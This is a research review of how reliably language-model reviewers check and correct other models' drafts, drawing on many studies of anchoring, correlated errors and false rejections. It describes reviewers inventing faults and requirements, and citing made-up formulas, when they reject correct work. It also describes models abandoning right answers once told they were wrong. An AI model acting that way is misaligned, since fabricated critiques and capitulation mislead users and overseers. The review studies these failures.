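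A full solution gives a reviewer more to judge than a bare answer, and Zhang and Shrestha's results suggest that reviewers make some use of it. When only the draft was right, the answer after a stronger model's review was right 76% of the time. When only the reviewer's own answer was right, the reviewer ended on the draft's wrong answer about 30% of the time. Stronger reviewers therefore adopted the draft's answer much more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. The comparison makes them look somewhat more discerning than they are, because in the first group they had no right answer of their own to give up.

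Newer models may also resist wrong reasoning better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the image-based test by Jawaid and colleagues. Turning on thinking also helps in some pairings. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B largely stopped following Llama's wrong answers but still followed those of the stronger Qwen3-32B.

### Mistakes that both models make

A reviewer may also accept a wrong draft because it would have made the same mistake itself. This looks like anchoring, but hiding the draft would not prevent the error. The only way to tell the two apart is to have the reviewer solve the problem without seeing the draft.

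In Zhang and Shrestha's counts, 38.9% of the questions had a wrong draft that was still wrong after the stronger model's review. That 38.9% consists of 9.8% that the reviewer got right when it worked alone and 29.1% that it also got wrong alone, though possibly in a different way from the draft. So the reviewer could have avoided only about a quarter of the surviving errors by working alone.

When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared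 with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that agreement should be judged against how attractive each wrong option is to models in general. Agreement also varied widely across four pairs of models tested on graduate-level science questions. Of the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%.

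Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, counting other models' answers as right whenever they matched the judge's. No judge read a draft, so anchoring could not have affected the results. The judges still overrated models weaker than themselves, because shared mistakes counted as right answers. They overrated models from their own company the most.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured shared errors in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 test pairs and were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they always err on the same pairs. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At these error rates, any two of them would share about six in ten of their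 errors. Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the answer key, which would make every accurate judge appear wrong.

The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was only 0.07. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, a frontier judge that errs on 11% of all pairs would err on about 14% of the pairs that a small model got wrong. Shared error should therefore matter much less when a strong model reviews a weak one than when two frontier models review each other. The strong model would not make most of the weak model's mistakes by itself, so anchoring is the greater danger when it reviews the weak model's reasoning.

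How much frontier models' errors overlap depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether the work of AI agents met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors that either model made, the equivalent for Hossain and colleagues' three judges would be about 42%. Many of the errors in checking requirements came from how strictly a model read them. On the coding tasks, for instance, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory.

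Two reviewers find more of the same errors when they are the same model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that were probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then compared reviews by that model, two Gemini models and GPT-5.4. Of the errors that at least one of two reviewers found, both found 52% when they were the same model and 37% to 46% when they were different models. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from a different one. The records of the Claude Opus 4.6 reviews are also partly unverified.

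## Why do reviewers change answers that were right?

Reviewers also object to correct answers. In one of Tanveer's olympiad problems, the generator counted the circles that pass through sets of three points in a triangle and correctly answered 17. The same model, acting as reviewer, wrote that some of the circles might be identical. It cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine notable points of any triangle. The generator changed its answer to 7 in response.

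A review can make a correct answer wrong if the reviewer mistakenly rejects it and the generator then changes it. A reviewer that writes the final answer can also introduce an error by solving the problem again and getting it wrong, or by making an unnecessary edit. A prompt that implies the draft contains an error may make any of these more likely.

### False rejections and how the generator responds

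Tanveer gave the same 100 drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to three reviewers from different model families: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After each rejection, Gemini revised its solution once.

| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections of the 48 wrong drafts | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
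| – generator corrected its answer | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – generator gave another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – generator kept its answer | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Rejections of the 52 right drafts | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| – generator gave a wrong answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – generator kept its answer | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy after review (52% before) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Gemini caught more errors than gpt-oss-20b, but its review helped less. The difference between 58% and 64% could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference in false rejections is almost certainly not due to chance, because Gemini rejected 17 correct drafts that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that Gemini accepted.

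Self-review did little visible harm because the generator kept its correct answer after most false rejections. It changed a correct answer in three cases, and each new answer was necessarily wrong because the problem had only one correct number. Tanveer attributes the low damage to this inertia in the generator and warns that it can make a poor reviewer look safe.

The warning is sound, but inertia does not fully describe what happened, because the generator changed its answer after 32 of the 41 justified rejections (78%) and only three of the 18 false ones (17%). Perhaps reworking a problem it had solved correctly tended to produce the same answer again, while its wrong answers were less stable.

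It is unclear why Gemini rejected so many of its own right answers when the models in Zhang and Shrestha's self-review test kept nearly all of theirs. Some of its critiques were made up. On a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, where the answer is 38, it cited without justification a formula that gives 42. Shortened solutions may also have contributed. Tanveer cut long solutions to their last 2,000 characters to stay within a provider's rate limit, and a reviewer that sees only the end of an argument may mistake a missing step for an unjustified one. But gpt-oss-20b saw the same shortened solutions and wrongly rejected only one.

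The count of one false rejection may be too low, because 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances. Counting them this way may also have hidden some errors that the model would have caught. It did no damage in this test, but there were too few cases to rule out a true damage rate of nearly 6%.

Tanveer's design cannot establish the title's claim that the reviewer's capability governs which drafts it rejects, because the three reviewers also differ in family and one of them wrote the drafts. Tanveer also gives no score for gpt-oss-20b working alone. Self-review may have done worse because the reviewer was judging its own work, not because it was less capable.

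Llama-3.1-8B made no right answers wrong, but only because it accepted almost every solution it reviewed. It praised one wrong solution step by step, up to a final answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. Its reviews doubled the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) but changed no answers.

### Critiques that the generator ignores or misuses

A generator that resists false objections may also resist justified ones. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared two ways of organising review on 4,181 olympiad problems, with the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. The first was a pipeline in which a planner broke the problem down, a solver wrote an answer, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back with advice. The second was a group discussion in which three peers worked on a shared answer that any could revise and all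 had to approve.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Useful critiques that led to a right answer | 5% | 29% |
| False objections that the system resisted | 92% | 71% |
| Right on the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline reviewer's objections were more often right, but the solver did not use most of its feedback. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. Keeping the reviewer separate from the solver also protected right answers from mistaken objections.

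At these rates, 100 objections in the pipeline would repair roughly four answers and put at most one right answer at risk, while 100 in the group discussion would repair about 18 and disturb about 10 right ones. The discussion has the larger net gain but does more damage per repair.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the solver respond more to the reviewer by requiring it to acknowledge each critique, but the share of useful critiques that changed the next answer fell from 34% to 18%. The solver could comply by writing a sentence and keeping its answer. Allowing more rounds of reflection raised first-submission accuracy by two points, but the study's measure of harm from misleading reviews rose from 0.083 to 0.183.

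Acting on more critiques does not always improve results. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 as the working model, the group discussion acted on 74% of useful critiques and the pipeline on only 9%, yet the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%).

A generator that acts on a justified objection may still not find the right answer. In Tanveer's experiment, when Gemini changed a wrong answer, the new answer was also wrong at least half the time, whether the critique came from Gemini itself or from gpt-oss-20b. The share was lower with gpt-oss-20b's critiques, but the difference could be due to chance.

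*Detection Without Correction* reports that 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong after the change, across 14 combinations of model and test. The models either debated with copies of themselves or reviewed their own answers, so the range is weak evidence about stronger reviewers. The paper treats every changed answer as a detected error. It also states that less than 2% of all changes replaced a right answer, which would mean that nearly all the bad changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

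One of the paper's own results contradicts this. GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions in three runs and changed 126 of them, and about 43 of the new answers were right. If it had changed almost none of its right answers, accuracy would have risen by about seven points. Instead, accuracy fell by two points, a net loss of 12 right answers, so about 55 right answers must have been lost. Unreadable answers could explain only about a dozen of those losses. Therefore, in at least half of the other 83 changes, the review probably replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

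### Solving the problem again and getting it wrong

Ning and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question that the weaker generator had answered correctly. The stronger reviewer gave a wrong answer whether it saw the draft, an empty draft, or no draft at all. It worked the problem out in its own way, without finding a fault in the draft's reasoning, and replaced the right answer with the wrong one it would have given anyway.

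Their published counts suggest this is typical of multiple-choice questions. Across both datasets and both pairs of models, the stronger reviewers changed 78 right drafts to wrong answers. In 64 of those cases (82%), the reviewer was also wrong both times it answered without the real draft. Some of the drafts were probably lucky guesses.

Re-solving explains fewer of these errors in Zhang and Shrestha's study. In about half of the cases where their stronger reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one, the reviewer had also missed the question when working alone. In the other half, the reviewer had solved the question alone, so reading a right draft somehow led it to a wrong answer.

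A reasoning model may keep working even after it has been given a correct solution. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested this on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They split each model's chain of thought at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". At each break, they inserted the full correct solution as though the model had written it, and let the model continue.

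The models often went on for thousands of tokens, questioning the solution or discarding it, although the researchers had expected them to adopt it and stop. On one hard problem, a small model called DeepScaleR almost always ended with a wrong answer even though it had been given the right one. Another response settled on the correct answer nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution appeared, and said only that it "might be correct" given the time available.

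This test is weak evidence about review today. The three models were small or had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and the paper does not report how often they rejected the solution overall. Nobody had asked them to check anything, and the inserted solution usually began with "Alternatively", so it read as one more idea to consider. Cheng and colleagues, who gave models complete drafts to check, found that correct drafts generally raised accuracy. But the test shows that a model can reject a correct solution that is already in its context.

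### Unnecessary edits

Code gives reviewers more chances to make unnecessary edits, because even a working program has something they could tidy up. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, Claude reviewed one of its own passing programs and changed how the program counted optional digits at a boundary, and the program then failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can mistake a delicate special case for code that needs cleaning up.

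In Ning and colleagues' counts for programming problems, reviewers seem to spoil code differently from multiple-choice answers. Their stronger reviewers spoiled 21 of 833 correct programs, or 2.5%. The reviewer also failed from both an empty stub and the bare question in only six of these cases, and in 12 it had produced a correct program from the stub. Inability to solve the problem therefore explains few of these failures, and many may be edits that went wrong. Some may also be chance, since the reviewer made only one attempt under each condition and might have failed a second attempt from the stub.

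### Faults that reviewers invent

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied the reasons reviewers give for rejecting correct code. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 short Python tasks met their requirements. Xiang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reviewers systematically overcorrect.

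The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main complaint:

- In 48%, the model said that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.
- In 14%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain.
- In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to".
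- In 12%, it misread the requirement.

Most of the models' complaints were that working programs did not work. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the requirements the models added may have been reasonable, because many tasks describe the program in a single sentence that leaves details open.

*RTLReviewBench* found similar behaviour in reviews of circuit designs. Its 12 reviewers rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Some misapplied the rules of the hardware language, such as those for how many bits a result keeps. Others invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to legal features of a newer dialect. The false-rejection rate ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

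Asking again does not remove these errors. The researchers asked three of the models for five verdicts each on every design. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the designs, and a majority vote did not improve accuracy. A model that misunderstands a rule will usually misunderstand it every time. All 12 reviewers were marked wrong on only one design, and they seem to have been right about it, because its specification did not match its reference solution.

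Whether a reviewer tends to miss errors or invent them depends on the model, the task and the instructions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, concludes that verifiers based on language models lean towards accepting answers. In one mathematics test, a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But another, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

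### Prompts that imply an error

Jin and Chen also varied the prompt. They asked for only a yes or no in one version, added an explanation in another, and also asked for a corrected program in the fullest. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
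|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs under the fullest prompt than when it gave only a verdict. GPT-4o became stricter with both correct and buggy programs, rejecting 120 correct ones, up from 43, and accepting no buggy ones, down from four.

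The form of the fullest prompt may explain much of why reviewers changed right answers. It asked for the verdict first, then for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was no. The explanation came too late to inform the verdict. A yes also ended the task, so a model that tends to complete every step of its instructions might have said no more often.

An experiment in *RTLReviewBench* supports the point about order. The standard format asked for the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. The researchers tried two changes on three models that gave short answers. Asking for the reason first raised their accuracy by eight points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step, but still after the verdict, lowered it by about one point. Both changes together raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly because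 the models rejected fewer correct designs. So asking for an explanation need not make a reviewer overcritical, as long as the explanation comes before the verdict.

Telling a model that its answer was wrong puts more direct pressure on it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) measured how often models gave up right answers after different follow-up messages, using 20 right answers per model. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned four of its 20, although models that were generally more willing to accept correction abandoned none. In a further test with GPT-5.2 and an older GPT-4 model, a critique overturned right answers only when it included a statement that the model had evaluated the problem incorrectly. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model may give up a right answer because it is told it was wrong, even when the rest of the critique would not have persuaded it.

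Some researchers therefore write neutral prompts. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to flag an error only if it can name a specific mistake. By contrast, Ning and colleagues' prompt for code asked the reviewer to "provide a corrected and improved version", with no option to return the draft unchanged.

Even so, their reviewers spoiled only 2.5% of correct programs. Zhang and Shrestha told their reviewers to keep a correct solution, and the stronger reviewers still spoiled 7.4% of correct drafts. The models and tasks differed too much to compare the two prompts fairly, but the results suggest that a capable reviewer can leave most correct answers alone despite a leading prompt, and that a neutral prompt does not keep a weaker reviewer from spoiling them.

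Asking a model to review can also change how readily it keeps or drops answers in general. In the simulator test in *SIRIS*, some models abandoned too many valid recommendations before review, and others kept too many invalid ones. Review reduced this imbalance in 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5.6 Terra's shift was large, but its score for telling valid recommendations from invalid ones rose by only one point, compared with 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra had mostly changed how readily it kept or dropped recommendations, which fixes some answers and spoils others without improving its judgement of individual cases.

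## Does stronger reasoning make a better reviewer?

A reviewer may be stronger because it answers more accurately on its own, reasons for longer, or is a newer or larger model. Answering accurately on its own mainly helps the reviewer supply a right answer. In Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, a stronger reviewer kept about 14 percentage points more of the right answers that only it had for every 10 points it was ahead of the generator. But this accuracy is a poor predictor of how often a reviewer makes a right draft wrong. In Bui and Mai's multiple-choice test, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini got the same number of questions right on their own, yet Haiku-4-5 made nearly twice as many right drafts wrong.

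### Thinking on and off

Zhang and Shrestha reran Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems with thinking turned on. It reviewed the same drafts as before, written by Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives its accuracy and the share of its own right answers that it kept after reading a wrong draft.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 82.8% | 96.4% |
| After reviewing Llama's drafts | 76.0% | 93.6% |
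| Kept against Llama's wrong drafts | 77% | 93% (252 of 270) |
| Kept against Qwen3-32B's wrong drafts | 13% (3 of 23) | 67% (43 of 64) |

Thinking improved Qwen3-8B's reviewed answers more than the answers it wrote alone. Even with thinking, Qwen3-8B scored 2.8 points lower when reviewing Llama's drafts than when answering alone, and 3.0 points lower when reviewing Qwen3-32B's, so seeing a draft still hurt slightly.

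Little of that handicap looks like anchoring when the drafts are Llama's. Qwen3-8B lost 18 right answers on problems that it had solved and Llama had not, and only three of those changed to Llama's answer. Part of the loss may be chance, because Qwen3-8B samples its text at random when thinking is on and may miss a problem that it solved the first time. But chance should also lead it to solve some problems that it missed before, so it does not readily explain a net loss.

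The counts also imply that, with thinking on, Qwen3-8B fixed at least 88% of Llama's wrong drafts and spoiled at most 7% of the right ones. Even at those limits, the break-even draft accuracy would be about 93%, compared with 75% for the average stronger reviewer with thinking off. These rates are for a weak generator's drafts, though, and a better generator would leave harder errors.

Zhang and Shrestha conclude that the reviewer, Qwen3-8B, still appears to follow a stronger generator. After reading Qwen3-32B's wrong drafts, it lost 21 right answers with thinking on, about the same as the 20 it lost with thinking off, and 14 of the 21 became Qwen3-32B's answer. But the share of cases in which it adopted the wrong answer fell sharply, from 17 of 23 (74%) with thinking off to 14 of 64 (22%) with thinking on. Some of those 14 may not be anchoring, since two models from the same family could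 make the same mistake independently.

Thinking also made the smaller model more accurate than Qwen3-32B, which had written its drafts with thinking off and got at most 87% of the problems right. The smaller model's review raised the drafts' accuracy by at least six points with thinking on, compared with 0.6 points with thinking off.

When three Qwen models with thinking on reviewed one another, the final answer was right in 47 of the 48 cases where only the generator had solved the problem alone, and in 24 of the 48 where only the reviewer had. These reviewers therefore still missed half the errors they had avoided when working alone, but almost never spoiled a right draft for a problem they had failed to solve themselves. The problems were too easy for these models, so the results show little else.

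The better reviews were also longer. Qwen3-8B wrote about 800 tokens per review with thinking off, but with thinking on it wrote about 2,900 for Llama's drafts and 4,000 for Qwen3-32B's.

### Leaving wrong answers and leaving right ones

Reasoning models learn to recheck what they have written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how well this helps them recover from a mistake. It inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished response, then let the model continue. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to mistakes models had actually made in their solutions.

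Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected the error when it came from the user but continued from it when it appeared to be their own. On average, their accuracy was 64.5% lower in the second case. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap. In six comparisons, either between related models or between the same model with thinking off and on, accuracy after an error in the model's own response was 5% to 57% without reasoning and 71% to 91% with it.

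Much of this gain seems to come from checking more readily. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the models without reasoning reached 70% to 90%, so they could already correct many of the errors but did not do so without the prompt. The difference probably comes from training data. A typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a change of mind, while a typical example in two large collections of reasoning chains contains dozens or more.

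Ordinary models correct errors more readily when the errors are in the prompt, which is where a reviewer reads the draft. Tsui compared the six pairs only on errors in the model's own response, so the gain for a reviewer could be much smaller. The inserted errors may also be easier than those a reviewer usually sees. When models were shown their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

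Every item in this test contains an error, so the test doesn't penalize a model for changing answers too often. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite failure, which they call harmful overthinking, where a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends on a wrong one. They cut each chain of thought at every line break and added a sentence that made the model answer immediately. They counted a chain as harmful if any of these early answers was right but the final one was wrong.

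| Model | Questions | Right with no reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Graduate science (GPQA) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 AIME mathematics | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S1 | Graduate science (GPQA) | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| Intern-S1 | 2025 AIME mathematics | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

The last column probably overstates how often the models had really solved the problem. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's chains contained about 125 steps on average, so a model that wavered between options could easily have picked the right one at some point by chance. Luck is less likely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the competition has only 30 problems. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues found that harmful overthinking was more common on open questions than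 on multiple-choice ones, which also suggests that lucky guesses don't explain every case.

Even so, full reasoning beat no reasoning by 19 to 33 points in all four rows. Stopping each chain at its first right answer would do better still, but that requires the answer key, as did the early self-correction experiments that never reviewed correct answers. In the image tests, a more practical rule, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of chains that abandoned a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

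The two lines of research are compatible, because Tsui counts only moves away from wrong answers and Caldarella and colleagues count only moves away from right ones. The two counts are similar to a reviewer's correction rate and damage rate. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make either move. A reviewer that thinks at length about a right draft could end up rejecting it, as the small reasoning models did in the experiment by Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues. But neither Tsui nor Caldarella and colleagues tested reviewers. The Qwen tests did, and in them thinking improved the balance between corrections and damage.

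### How to test whether a reviewer finds the faulty step

A reviewer can reach the right answer without finding the error, so researchers also test directly whether it can find errors. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,999 step-by-step solutions to school word problems and variations on them, written by a small mathematics model. About half were correct. In the others, human annotators marked the first step after which the solution was no longer heading towards the right answer, and explained the mistake. A solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as wrong. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor settled disagreements.

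The model under test reads the question and the solution and says whether the solution is correct. If it says no, it must name the first wrong step and give the reason. The score combines three measures:

- how well the model separates correct solutions from wrong ones
- the share of wrong solutions in which it names the right step
- the share in which it also gives the right reason.

For the first measure, Zeng and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. If A is the number of correct solutions the model accepts, B the correct ones it rejects, C the wrong ones it rejects and D the wrong ones it accepts, then:

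MCC = (AC − BD) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + D)(B + C))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Llama-3-8B rejected 98% of the wrong solutions but also 97% of the correct ones, so its MCC was only 0.05. The larger Llama-3-70B rejected 83% of the wrong solutions and 32% of the correct ones, for an MCC of 0.51. It correctly identified the step containing the error in only 39% of the wrong solutions.

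Changing the prompt alone can shift the balance between missed errors and false alarms. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama-3-70B's false rejections fell from 32% to 11%, but its rejections of wrong solutions also fell, from 83% to 66%.

Long chains of thought need a different kind of label, because a reasoning model may make several mistakes, abandon an approach and start again. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) divided 1,236 chains from mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning into an average of 16 sections each. Annotators with graduate degrees then marked every faulty section.

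Their main score, F1, combines recall (the share of faulty sections that the reviewer flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are right). If a chain has three faulty sections and a reviewer flags four sections, two of them correctly, its recall is 67%, its precision 50% and its F1 57%.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, extended this kind of test to problems that require expert knowledge. Their five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed or annotated with specific errors. They point out that most research on supervising AI checks only whether a judge reaches the right verdict. A judge that rejects a flawed solution for a false reason may fail on the next problem. On some of the tasks, human experts outperformed the best models of early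 2025.

### Do reasoning models find more faulty steps?

The early results conflict. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models, the first widely used reasoning models, beat the other leading models by more than 20 points on the word problems. But He and colleagues found no such advantage on long chains of thought. The table pairs three reasoning models with related models that do not reason at length.

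| Model | Reasoning model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.3% | 28.1% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 30.1% | 28.6% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 17.2% | 18.7% | 16.3% |

All three reasoning models flagged a smaller share of the faulty sections than their counterparts, and only DeepSeek-R1 was more precise. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model without reasoning training, scored highest, at 40.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek-R1, because it had written some of the chains itself and scored 36% lower on those than on other models' chains.

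Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. The word-problem solutions averaged about 100 words, and a reasoning model could solve the problem itself and look for the first line that disagreed with its own solution. The long chains averaged more than 4,400 tokens, and He and colleagues asked reviewers to find every faulty section. Knowing the right answer helps much less there, because a chain can contain errors in approaches that the model later drops. All the reviewers scored lower as the chains grew longer, and most spotted calculation errors more easily than strategy errors.

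The long-chain test also provides little evidence about false alarms on correct drafts. He and colleagues selected chains that an automatic check had marked as probably wrong, so few were entirely correct.

These scores are nearly two years old and no longer describe the best models. But more recent results do not show that models automatically get better at finding faults as their general ability improves. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten late 2026 models, and both the best and the worst at writing code accepted most of the wrong code they reviewed.

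### Swapping only the reviewer

The cleanest way to test the effect of a reviewer's strength is to change only the reviewer. Su, Tian and Song (2025) did this in *Chain-of-thought Reviewing and Correction for Time Series Question Answering*, using questions about series of measurements, such as weather or financial data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought, and the reviewer found the first wrong step, deleted it and everything after it, and added a comment. DeepSeek-R1 then continued from there, and the process ran for up to three rounds.

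The researchers trained a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on these corrected chains. They tested only the student and did not score the chains directly. The table shows the student's accuracy on three kinds of question, and what happened when they replaced the generator instead.

| Reviewer | Generator | Multiple choice | True or false | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.5% | 76.6% | 57.2% |
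| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 60.3% | 68.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Distill | DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4% | 66.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.9% | 64.8% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 62.4% | 74.2% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57.3% | 61.8% | 49.6% |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was a better reviewer than DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base. Qwen2.5-14B-Distill, a reasoning version of a Qwen model, was also better than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is the same size. But reasoning was not all that mattered, because DeepSeek-V3 did better than the much smaller distilled Qwen, even though Su and colleagues describe the Qwen model as the stronger reasoner.

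Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 also lowered the score on true-or-false questions more when it was the reviewer (8.6 points) than when it was the generator (2.4 points). This suggests that reasoning training was especially useful for review in this system. But a strong reviewer could not make up for a very weak generator. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated the chains and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them, the student scored slightly lower than a baseline without the review step.

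The reviewer in this experiment saw the correct answer, so it did not need to work out whether a draft was wrong and had little reason to reject a right one. The results therefore measure how well a reviewer locates and explains an error, not its damage rate. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences, such as the 1.3 points between the two Qwen reviewers on true-or-false questions, may be due to chance.

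### Newer and larger reviewers

Buyers usually choose a stronger reviewer based on how the developer describes its models. Song's experiment included reviewers from three tiers, as described by the developer, and used 30 pieces of work with five planted errors in each. The reviewers listed the errors they found but did not correct the work. In one version they saw the original request and the work, and in the other they saw only the work.

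| Reviewer | Recall, with request | Precision, with request | Recall, work only | Precision, work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (top tier) | 38.4% | 28.6% | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (middle) | 24.9% | 30.6% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (lightweight) | 20.0% | 35.1% | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Higher-tier reviewers found more of the planted errors, but a smaller share of their findings matched one. By a rough calculation, GPT-5.4 with the request listed about seven findings for each piece of work, two of which matched a planted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed about three, one of which matched. Some of GPT-5.4's other findings may have been correct, since a real fault that nobody had planted also counted against it. But someone would still have to check about five unmatched findings for each piece of work, compared with two for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

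GPT-5.4's advantage was largest for faults such as missing ways to recover from a failure. With the request, it found 34% of these, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also found more factual errors, though by a smaller ratio (58% against 48% and 35%). Some false alarms came from gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, such as when it flagged a newer feature or tool as nonexistent. In a keyword-based count, about one in ten false alarms was of this kind, and the share was highest for the lightweight model.

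The comparison is weaker than it appears in the table. Song left out 14 reviews that crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The F1 scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the request differ by 8.3 points. The p-value for this difference is 0.02 if the failed reviews are left out and 0.07 if they count as having found nothing. Neither p-value is corrected for the number of comparisons in the study.

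GPT-5.4 also differed from the Gemini models in ways other than tier. It came from another company and a later generation, and it ran as an agent that could read files. Comparing the two Gemini models with each other is cleaner, but the difference between them is small. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

### Which part of review improves

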